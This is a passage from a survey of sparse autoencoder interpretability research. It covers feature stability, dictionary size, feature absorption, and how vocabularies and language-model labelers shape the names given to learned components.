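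Keeping only the components that recur leaves a set that is easier to name, even though the filter doesn't use words. This is a bias toward human vocabulary only if unnamed concepts recur less often than named ones with the same frequency and geometry.

Frequency explains little of the link, although the unstable units were active on 0.18 percent of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44 percent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how well statistics from a single run can rank stable units above unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequency alone scored 0.610. Neighbor crowding, a measure of how closely other units surround a given one, scored above 0.8 by itself, and six statistics together scored 0.869.

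Crowding is a plausible cause of instability if several units share a small region that an SAE can divide in many equally good ways, as with the circle of weekdays. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable units, as a group, cover much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions change. They also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the directions for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

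This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable unit in GPT-2. Where it does apply, only the region belongs to the network, and each run may produce its own set of sensible labels.

The seed test can also reveal problems that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable units fell sharply, but label scores could still be high. Training the SAE for longer makes more units stable only up to a point, and about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

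Label scores also don't reliably improve as the components become more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of units that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 to 29 percent with more data. Label scores showed no such trend, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Training on unusually varied activations instead of a random sample raised label scores in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. Topic models have the same tradeoff between readability and fit.

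### Dictionary size

A dictionary, the SAE's list of directions, can also be too small or too large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives a complete list of components that can't be divided. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units, and moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the new unit had supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the combined SAE contained the same information twice.

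Both happened. Of the 1,536 units in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768, including one for "make sure". Units of this kind tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries tend to have the opposite problem of fusing concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six units can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. Nine units, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favors a single "blue square" unit over separate "blue" and "square" units once the dictionary is large enough to hold all nine.

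To look for such fusions, they trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 units. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "famous people", "German", "electricity" and "words starting with a capital E". Given the labels of a unit's parts, a language model picked the unit's own label from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. But the wrong options came from random units, so a rough match in topic was often enough to identify the right one. The second SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so it is unclear how much of the Einstein unit its parts account for.

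Researchers can't use labels to decide which size is right, because "blue", "square" and "blue square" are all good descriptions. If they choose the size whose units best match single English words, the level of detail comes from English. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, which at least makes the reason for the choice explicit.

### Components with arbitrary exceptions

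Some components fit their labels almost perfectly but fail on cases that look no different from the rest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a unit in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter.

A second unit, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, contributed the "starts with S" direction instead. Its own direction contained about a fifth as much of that direction as the main unit's did, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

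Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Using one unit for each direction, both at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2λ. A single unit in the direction (p + c)/√2, at strength √2, reconstructs exactly the same activation. The penalty is then λ if it counts active units, or about 1.41λ if it adds up their strengths. One unit can represent both directions because "short" always starts with S, so c never occurs without p.

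In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the unit for the more general feature did not activate if the specific one was present. This failure, called absorption, appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

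Activating examples can't reveal the problem because they leave out the inputs on which a unit doesn't activate, so the label "starts with S" looks more accurate than it is. An accurate label would be something like "starts with S, except 'short'", which no language has a word for. But the model does represent the ordinary human concept, and the SAE's training produced the strange one. A component that is hard to name may be an artifact of this sort, so it isn't yet evidence of an alien concept.

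### What an adjective does to the active set

Even if single units make sense, the whole set active on an input may not behave like a description of the input's meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the units active on the noun dropped out when the adjective was added, and more dropped out as the number of adjectives rose to five. The researchers had expected the original units to stay active while the adjective added others, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

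Absorption is probably not the main cause, because an SAE design meant to reduce it showed similar losses. The network itself may explain some of the losses, because about 60 percent of the lost units in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, and the model may already have used their information. The lost units had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed.

The expectation comes from how people combine concepts. A unit that responds to a noun directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The loss rate therefore mixes failures of the SAE with distinctions in the network that people would not count as a change of meaning. In either case, comparing the two lists of labels would suggest that the shovel itself had changed.

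Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the overlap between active sets follows human judgments of typicality, such as the judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The two rankings were essentially uncorrelated, so readable components evidently don't have to combine into human categories.

### Stabilized dictionaries and the use of unstable ones

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more reproducible. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps directions from settling where there are no data. It reported a large gain in stability. In a rebuttal, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the archetypal runs all began from the same cluster centers, which may largely explain why the final dictionaries agreed. A fair test would start the runs from different points and check whether the dictionaries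 converge.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) presents the same objection but attributes it to the pair's own concurrent work, so it is not independent confirmation. Their alternative requires the dot product of each unit's detecting weights and its direction to equal 1. In ordinary SAEs, this dot product is near zero for many units, and those units are also less likely to reappear in another SAE. The constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more alike, and the advantage appeared early in training.

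Such methods are hard to compare because they measure stability differently. Brzozowski and Chung average each direction's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also counts shared units by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, but it filters out units whose detecting weights and direction are only weakly aligned.

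In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, standard ReLU autoencoders, an older design, were more stable than TopK autoencoders but reconstructed activations less accurately. Fewer than 1 percent of the ReLU units were unstable, compared with about 10 percent of the TopK units. At similar sparsity, the ReLU autoencoder explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, and TopK explained 89 percent. To avoid this tradeoff, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled units from many TopK runs, removed duplicates, and used the units that recurred most to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

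None of these methods uses a list of words. But pooling by recurrence favors units that people find easier to label, so a stabilized dictionary may make the network look more human than it is. The discarded units matter less individually, since removing four times as many unstable units as stable ones did less damage to GPT-2's predictions. But during the further training, some stable units drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

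Paulo and Belrose pragmatically treat an SAE's units as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the list of features the model really uses. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, offers some support. Units from different SAE seeds matched poorly, but a measure of how localized the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks. Retraining varies the network's seed, though, and a better comparison would vary the SAE's. A more direct test would be to ablate the matching regions from two SAEs of the same network. If the outputs changed in the same way, the region would belong to the network, however each SAE's units were labeled.

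## Naming components from a fixed list of words

The simplest way to name a component is to prepare a list of words and pick the one that fits best. Network Dissection did this, but every concept on its list needed images that people had marked by hand. *Discover-then-Name*, by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, needs only the words. Anyone can add or remove words without retraining or changing the components, so if a label then changes, the list must be the reason. The paper is therefore an early controlled demonstration of how a vocabulary affects what researchers report.

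### How the nearest-word rule works

The method relies on CLIP, an image network and a text network trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. Because these lists share one space, a direction found in image activations can be compared directly with a word's list.

Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for the images in CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures, without using the captions. In their main experiments, each activation has 1,024 numbers and the SAE has 8,192 units. They then ran the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text network. A unit c with direction p gets the label

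label(c) = arg max cos(p, T(v)), taken over all words v in the list,

where T(v) is the text network's output for the word v. The paper prints "arg min", which would choose the worst word on the list, but its text makes clear that the authors meant the closest one. If unit c alone were active, the SAE would rebuild an activation that points along p. The rule therefore asks which word CLIP would match with an image that contained this one concept and nothing else.

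The list plays no part in training the SAE, but words influenced which SAE the researchers used. They chose its settings by checking how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet photos from the rebuilt activations, and CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with the names of the classes. An SAE that preserved distinctions that have no name at the expense of those between ImageNet's classes would have scored lower. The effect may be small, since accurate reconstruction preserves both kinds of distinction.

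The labels were accurate enough for at least one practical use. The training images in Waterbirds-100, a set of bird photos, always show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used five components for each kind of bird, read the ten labels, and kept only the components whose labels named birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull". Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 86.6 percent on land birds over water, and from 57.5 to 71.3 percent on water birds over land. Keeping only the other components made both much worse. This is better evidence that the labels are accurate than a gallery of well-chosen images, although each label only had to be right about whether its component concerned birds.

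### Changing the list

Two SAE components received the label "bridges", even though the images that activated them showed different kinds of bridge. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list, each component received the phrase that matched its images. When they instead removed "bridges", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge, respectively.

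They did the same with two components labeled "tree", and their slides for *Discover-then-Name* identify the units by number.

| Component | Word removed | Original list | Phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge component 1 | prague | bridges | arch bridge |
| Bridge component 2 | lisbon | bridges | suspension bridge |
| Unit 7446 | ornaments | tree | christmas tree |
| Unit 8167 | branches | tree | tree in field |

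The SAE had already separated the two kinds of bridge, but with the original list both were labeled "bridges". Someone reading the labels would probably take the second "bridges" for a duplicate. In another test, Rao and colleagues compared their results with 102 attributes that people had marked in photos of scenes. They merged components with the same label because they needed one score per attribute. But merging the two bridge components would have lost a real distinction, the same risk as with ACE's ocean clusters.

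The label "Prague" is forced but plausible, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the component responds to arch bridges wherever they are. "Ornaments" is less misleading because it describes part of what the images show.

These examples show that the list can determine the label, but not how often it does. The paper presents a few selected pairs and doesn't count how many of the 8,192 labels change with the list. Someone also had to look at the images and think of "suspension bridge" before adding it. The experiment recovered distinctions that a list of single words couldn't express but that English can express in two or three words. It didn't test a distinction for which English has no short phrase.

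### Why every component gets a name

The rule gives each component the word with the highest cosine, however low that cosine is. If a component's cosines with three words are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09, the rule returns the first word, just as it would if that word's cosine were 0.9. One of the ten labels in the bird experiment was "clic".

Adding words to the list can raise a component's best cosine but never lower it, so a longer list makes every component look at least as well named, even if the new words are irrelevant. A rough calculation shows how high a match can score by chance. The cosine between two random directions in 1,024 dimensions is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03, away from zero. The best of 20,000 such cosines is usually around 0.13, and the best of 100,000 is about 0.14. Real word embeddings are not spread out at random, so the true baseline may be quite different, but applying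 the same naming rule to random directions would measure it.

With a similarity threshold, the rule leaves a component unnamed if its best cosine is too low. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used the nearest-word rule but acknowledged that it assigns a word however poor the match. They therefore kept a unit's best word only if its cosine was above 0.42 and more than twice the runner-up's. In one SAE with 6,144 units, 140 units passed, or about 2 percent.

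The other 98 percent may still include units that represent things people have words for. The vocabulary contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", for example. A unit that responds to blue should match all three about equally well, so it would fail the runner-up test. The authors note that they can't draw firm conclusions from the counts because of such near-duplicates.

A cutoff of 0.42 also has no fixed meaning. The SAE subtracts a learned constant from each activation, and researchers can choose whether to subtract it from the word embeddings too. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the best cosines reached only 0.15 to 0.2 with this second subtraction, while good matches scored above 0.42 without it. More than 95 percent of words kept the same best unit either way, so the order of the matches was fairly reliable, but whether a component counted as nameable depended on the subtraction.

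### How people judged the names

Rao and colleagues also asked people whether the labels made sense. The researchers ranked the SAE's units by cosine similarity to their assigned word and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. They added nine of CLIP's own neurons for comparison. For each component, 22 participants saw its label and twelve images, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept that people could understand, and whether the word described it. They could also answer "not applicable" to the second question.

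The SAE's units were generally more consistent than CLIP's neurons. Components closely aligned with their word were more consistent than poorly aligned ones. Most of the consistent SAE units also had accurate names, but participants found some consistent components badly named.

The cosine therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, though five components per level are too few to establish how reliable it is. The design may also have strengthened the link, because participants saw the word while they judged the images, and a good word can help people notice what twelve pictures have in common. One of the practice examples paired an unclear set of images with the word "specified", which is unlikely to help anyone find a theme. The odd-one-out test for ACE avoided this problem because participants judged the images without a suggested name. Showing the images first and the word afterward would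 separate the two judgments here.

### A missing word or no coherent concept

Rao and colleagues offer two explanations for a poor name. The list may lack the right word, since it is finite and contains only single words, or the component may not correspond to any consistent concept that people can interpret. The two ratings help distinguish these explanations. If people agree that the images belong together but reject the label, a word may be missing. If they can't see what the images share, a longer list probably won't help.

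The vocabulary experiment directly tests the first explanation. A person looks at the images, writes down what they share, adds that phrase to the list and runs the rule again. For the bridges, the rule then selected the new phrases, so the original list had lacked the right words.

If the rule doesn't select a good phrase, the matching is at fault, a possibility that neither explanation covers. This may already have happened in another of the paper's SAEs, where a unit labeled "bros" responded to images of two people, two dogs, two rats or two cats. If that description is right, "two" would be a better label, and it is surely among the 20,000 most frequent English words. But the unit may instead respond to something closer to companionship, which the images alone can't rule out.

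*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) identifies a likely cause of such failures. Nearest-word naming depends on directions that mean the same thing for images and text, which an ordinary SAE doesn't guarantee. A component can therefore be coherent for images and still get the wrong name, even when the right word is on the list. The paper trained a simple classifier to detect blond hair from CLIP's activations, then used named components to work out which concepts the classifier relied on. An SAE that encouraged images and text to share units did this much better than an ordinary one.

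More than one label can fit a unit's activating images. A unit labeled "pupil" responded to the eyes of people, other mammals and insects. In CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, its top images included sunflowers, a wheel and a flower pot seen from above. Rao and colleagues regard these as reasonable approximations in a dataset with few close-ups of eyes. The unit could also represent any round thing with a distinct center, for which English has no everyday word. It also responded to an ophthalmologist's office, which favors the label they gave it. Comparing its activation on eyes with its activation on wheels would help to decide between the two interpretations, because a list of top images from each dataset doesn't show the difference in strength.

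### Longer lists and several components per word

In *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers criticize earlier naming for its limited vocabulary and imprecise names. They use a larger, more detailed list and consider how components relate to one another. Their SAE works on small patches of an image. If one component is nearly always active in the patches where another is active, they treat the first as the second's parent. For example, "turtle" could be the parent of both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell".

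These relations come from patterns of activity, so they exist before anyone chooses a word. They could distinguish two kinds of bridge even if the list had one word for both. But the labels still come from a list, and Wittenmayer and colleagues use the relations mainly to choose better words from it.

Matching can also start from the words. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) take attributes that people have marked in images and look for the set of SAE units that best reproduces each one. Their procedure adds one unit at a time, choosing the one that best covers the images still unexplained, and stops when another unit no longer helps. An attribute counts as present if any unit in its set is active. This suits concepts that the SAE has split into varieties, as happened with "bridge". The method did consistently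 better than matching each attribute to a single unit.

Klotz and colleagues found that larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match more attributes because they have more candidate units, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The nearest-word rule needs a similar correction when the word list grows. But Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts people understand, so a unit that tracks a distinction missing from the list gets no credit, as in Network Dissection.

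### Other ways to match a vocabulary

CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, can name neurons in networks other than CLIP. It records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a collection, uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image, and picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses. The neuron doesn't have to share a space with words, but the method still depends on the word list and on how well CLIP matches words to images. Rao and colleagues took their 20,000-word list from this work and used the method to name CLIP's neurons in their user study.

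*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP so that its features are sparse and respond to both images and text. It names each feature by running 98,619 words through the network and finding which ones activate that feature most. For most features, the top words and the top images agreed. Readers can spot a doubtful label when the two lists disagree, which they could not do with only a single nearest word.

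*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's vocabulary when learning the SAE directions. A language model stores an embedding for every token it can read, so every SAE direction has a nearest token. In ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2, the cosine between a direction and its nearest token was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Random directions would score about 0.15 by the rough calculation above, so these nearest tokens may mean very little. *VASAE* therefore adds a term to the training loss that rewards each direction for being close to some token. In the first eleven layers, 89 to 94 percent of directions then had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token, compared with none in the ordinary SAEs.

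Averaged across GPT-2's layers, both kinds of SAE explained 96.5 percent of the variance, so reconstruction error didn't distinguish the dictionary shaped by words from the other one. But when the researchers fixed the SAE's directions to be exactly the token embeddings, its reconstruction was worse than a constant guess.

The high share of aligned directions may overstate how word-like GPT-2's activations are. It gives equal weight to all of the SAE's 50,257 units, including any that are rarely or never active, and training could align those with tokens with almost no penalty. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was strong in the first layer but unstable in the last. Zhang and colleagues treat a token name as a way to find a direction, and say that the direction's meaning still has to be established from when it is active and what it does.

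A method that doesn't use a fixed list can still depend on a vocabulary. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a language model that takes images as input to write 16 descriptions of each unlabeled picture. CLIP scores each description by how much better it fits its own picture than other pictures, and *S²COPE* then trains the language model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. After ten rounds, classifiers that used only the resulting phrases were 7.37 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on each dataset, averaged over eight datasets.

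The phrases can also reveal features nobody was looking for. On photos of skin lesions, the model produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which describe colored calibration patches that appear with benign lesions. A classifier can mistake these patches for a sign that a lesion is harmless. Removing the training images that the phrases flagged and retraining the classifier cut the errors caused by inserting a patch from 74.9 to 59.9 percent.

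S²COPE describes pictures, not the components of another network, so it isn't a direct replacement for the nearest-word rule. Xiang and colleagues also concede that its results depend on CLIP and on the vocabulary the language model learned in earlier training. The language model must be able to phrase a distinction before CLIP can reward it. CLIP must also represent the distinction, or a correct description will score no better than a vague one.

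## Naming components by free description

In free description, a person or a language model looks at inputs that activate a component and writes whatever phrase seems to fit, instead of choosing from a word list. The labeler can write "suspension bridge" after seeing the pictures, even if nobody thought of that label in advance. But the labeler is still limited to existing words and has to pick one of the many descriptions that fit the same examples.

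### From activating examples to a label

Researchers usually start by running a large amount of text through the network and recording where each component is active. They then select some passages for a component, mark the words that activate it (often with double angle brackets), and sometimes note how strongly each one does so. They show the passages to a labeler and ask what the marked words have in common.

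Labeling neurons by hand is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then score each label by using it to predict the neuron's activity. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. More than 1,000 neurons (roughly one in 300) had labels that, by GPT-4's scoring, accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Most of those neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that were. OpenAI suggested that some neurons may respond to many distinct things, while others may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for.

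In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to SAE units. For each unit, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 40 passages of 32 tokens each, taken from a sample of 10 million tokens. They put the cost of labeling a million units at $200. Because the passages are short, a unit that tracks something over several pages will probably get a poor label. The choice of text also determines which units can be labeled at all. In an SAE with 131,000 units for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the units were never active in the sample, but only 1 percent were inactive in a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

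In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use SAE labels to compare large collections of text. Their toolkit reuses 61,521 published labels for an SAE with 65,536 units, and they write new labels where the old ones seem doubtful. For each new label, they show a language model ten texts that activate the unit, with the active words marked, and ten that don't. They ask the model for the most specific and concise property that the active texts have and the others lack. They also tell it to read the words before each mark, since the unit may respond to a pattern that begins earlier.

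### What the instructions reward

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that sorts a component's examples into groups and asks Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each group separately. Like the other two prompts compared here, its prompt steers the labeler toward certain kinds of answer.

| Instruction | Prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a "concise final description" | Paulo and colleagues | Favors distinctions that already have a word |
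| Leave out examples that are uninformative | Paulo and colleagues | May hide examples that don't fit |
| Give a "unified property" instead of a list, if possible | Jiang and colleagues | Puts a mixture under one general term |
| Look for "overarching concepts" and don't quote the texts | *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | Turns a response to particular words into a topic |

These requests are reasonable when someone has to read thousands of labels, and the toolkit also prompts the model to be specific. But a limit on length favors concepts with short names. "Sky" takes one word, while "wall between a vent and a door" takes seven, even if a network separates the two equally well. A word limit therefore depends on vocabulary, unlike a limit on how many units can be active. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to account for length in future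 scores, which would extend the same preference to scoring.

Neither the toolkit's prompt nor PRISM's tells the labeler what to do if the examples have nothing in common. The toolkit requires an answer with a field for the label and no field for "none", so a model that follows the instructions has to name something. An explicit option to report no common property would be easy to add.

### Why examples never settle the label

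The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that two descriptions can fit the same evidence equally well but lead to different predictions. In a version of his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 1 January 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if nobody examines an emerald before 2100, the first description implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

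"Green" is simpler than "grue" only for people who already have the word "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. People who had grown up using "grue" and "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Goodman concluded that people extend a description to new cases when they have often used it that way before, and he called such descriptions entrenched.

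The examples a labeler sees can fit many different labels. Ten active and ten inactive texts rule out every label that misclassifies any of the twenty, but the remaining labels can still sort another 1,000 texts into active and inactive in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways. The labeler returns one of these labels, so something besides the examples must also influence its choice. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods, which could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or could be counting sentences. A list of passages with the periods marked fits both explanations.

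Some components do resemble "grue". Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE unit that detects most words starting with S but not "short". Preferring entrenched descriptions is still a good rule for emeralds, and often for networks trained on human text. But it misleads the labeler when the network or the discovery method departs from human habits, and a search for the network's own concepts is supposed to find those cases.

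### Does a language model inherit the preference?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect it to. Suppose that an ideal labeler compares labels A and B in light of examples E. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the examples fit both labels equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the choice depends only on how plausible each label was beforehand. A language model gets its expectations from human text, where "green" is far more common than "grue". Real models aren't ideal labelers, but they are trained to predict the words people would use.

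Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, make a preference of this kind explicit. They don't ask a model to write a label. They start with a spread of probabilities over all the tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, and adjust it until it settles on one token that lets the model predict where a component is active. The adjustment minimizes

L = L_acc + λ_ent L_ent + λ_kl L_kl

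L_acc measures the prediction error, and L_ent penalizes spreading the probability over many tokens. L_kl penalizes tokens to which the model gives low probability as a label at that point in the prompt. The two λ values weight the two penalties.

Once all the probability is on one token, L_kl equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that token in advance. L_kl is 4.6 for a token the model expected one time in a hundred and 9.2 for one it expected one time in ten thousand. An unexpected word is therefore chosen only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its higher L_kl. In an ordinary prompt, nobody can see or adjust this trade-off. Varying λ_kl would show how much the labels depend on it, but Schulz and Fallows tuned the settings for each component and didn't test this systematically.

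The method was tested on artificial components whose correct labels were known. A component for numbers got the label "number". One for Chinese text got the Chinese characters for "Chinese", although the prompt was in English, so the vocabulary familiar to a model may differ from that of the person reading the labels. A component for mammals got "animal" when the texts mentioned few animals other than mammals, and "mamm", the start of "mammal", when the texts were balanced. Since "mammal" is an everyday word, the label "animal" came from a lack of contrasting examples rather than a limited vocabulary.

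The evidence from real components is indirect. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person scored about the same. The models may share people's preferences, or all three may just have described the same examples competently. Stock phrases in published labels are more suggestive. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) prints a random sample of 25 published labels for SAE units in Gemma 2 2B. Twelve begin with "references to" or "terms related to", including "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "terms related to bonuses and rewards". Such phrases make almost any component look like a topic detector, regardless of what it does.

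A better test would give a labeler the same number of examples from each of two artificial components. Their rules would be equally complex, but only one rule would have an everyday name. If the labeler recovered that rule more often, the gap would directly measure its preference for rules with everyday names, because nothing else would differ.

### Labels that change with the dataset

A description can also fit every example and still depend on where the examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT had a clear theme in one dataset and a different clear theme in another. They attribute this partly to each common dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

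More examples from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem, since they would have supported the same label. Jiang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their toolkit. When they relabeled every unit using a general text collection and a set of chatbot conversations, searches by label improved on texts resembling those two sources, which means that a label partly describes the texts used to write it.

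### Several descriptions for one component

A single label will mislead if a component responds to several unrelated things. The PRISM method therefore takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a component's activity, sorts them by similarity into five groups, and has Gemini describe the 20 strongest passages in each. OpenAI's researchers had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives it separate descriptions for quantities and periods of time, for personal experiences or opinions, and for "a" and "an" before nouns.

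To score a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that match it. The score is the probability that one of these activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single labels by Bills and colleagues. But PRISM had five attempts at each neuron instead of one. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, hardly better than the single labels. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions from other neurons, the best of them also averaged 0.65. The real descriptions clearly contain information about their neurons, but much of the advantage over single labels may come from having more attempts.

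The researchers also tested the method on passages with no theme to find. They replaced the strongest passages with random ones, shuffled them into random groups with random words marked, and had Gemini describe the groups as usual. They expected it to be unable to give a coherent shared description. The best score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the average from 0.65 to 0.54, about as low as with other neurons' descriptions.

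They conclude that their descriptions are faithful to the examples. The test supports this, but it doesn't show whether Gemini invented themes for random passages. Descriptions of those passages would score badly whether Gemini invented a theme, listed unrelated topics or wrote something vague, and the paper doesn't report how often it did each. To measure invented themes, the researchers would need to count the random groups that Gemini described with one confident theme.

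Some published descriptions list unrelated topics because the labeler failed to find a theme. One for GPT-2 XL reads "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances". Another lists customer service, religious texts, television series, golf rules and summer camps. These are poor labels, but readers can see from them that the examples have little in common. "Everyday life" would have looked better but been less informative. If the prompt discourages lists, readers lose this sign that the labeler found no theme.

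One of the paper's authors also labeled the groups for six components without seeing Gemini's descriptions. For a component that responded to units of time, the labels largely agreed. For a neuron that responded to many things, the author wrote labels such as "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". Six components and one person are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if the labeler's habits matter more when the examples have less in common.

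### When the reference label is wrong

Labelers also make plain mistakes, and some go unnoticed because other researchers treat the published labels as correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a model to describe SAE units, using labels from the public website Neuronpedia as the reference. A language model then scored how well each new description matched the published one. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest possible score and traced 43.5 percent of these apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong published labels, and only about 28 percent to real mistakes by the trained model. In most of the remaining cases, the unit was active too rarely to describe well, and in the others the language model's score was wrong.

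One unit was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its published label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which is much closer. The published label is a forced label, but a lack of vocabulary didn't cause the error, since English has words for contrast.

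The researchers looked only at cases where two descriptions disagreed completely, so 43.5 percent isn't the share of all published labels that are bad. The trained model learned from the same published labels and may repeat some of their errors, but a wrong label that both labelers would choose would never have entered the sample.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard by treating a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. By this standard, even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and they predicted little or nothing about the neuron's causal role. The paper ends by asking whether neurons are the right thing to explain and whether natural language is a good medium for doing so. Polysemantic neurons would produce many such errors in any medium. It is also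 unclear whether SAE units are easier to label. Paulo and colleagues found them much easier to label than neurons, while *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* found the opposite with a different test and different models.

### What people and machines each leave out

People also lose details when they label units, as an example from Grindrod shows. Holism is the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. A rival view would be that SAE units are basic units of meaning that combine to form the meanings of words, so Grindrod examines what the units do. In the phrase "growing grim", from *Moby-Dick*, four SAE units account for nearly all of the activity on "growing". A person gave each unit a short label, and a language model gave each a longer one.

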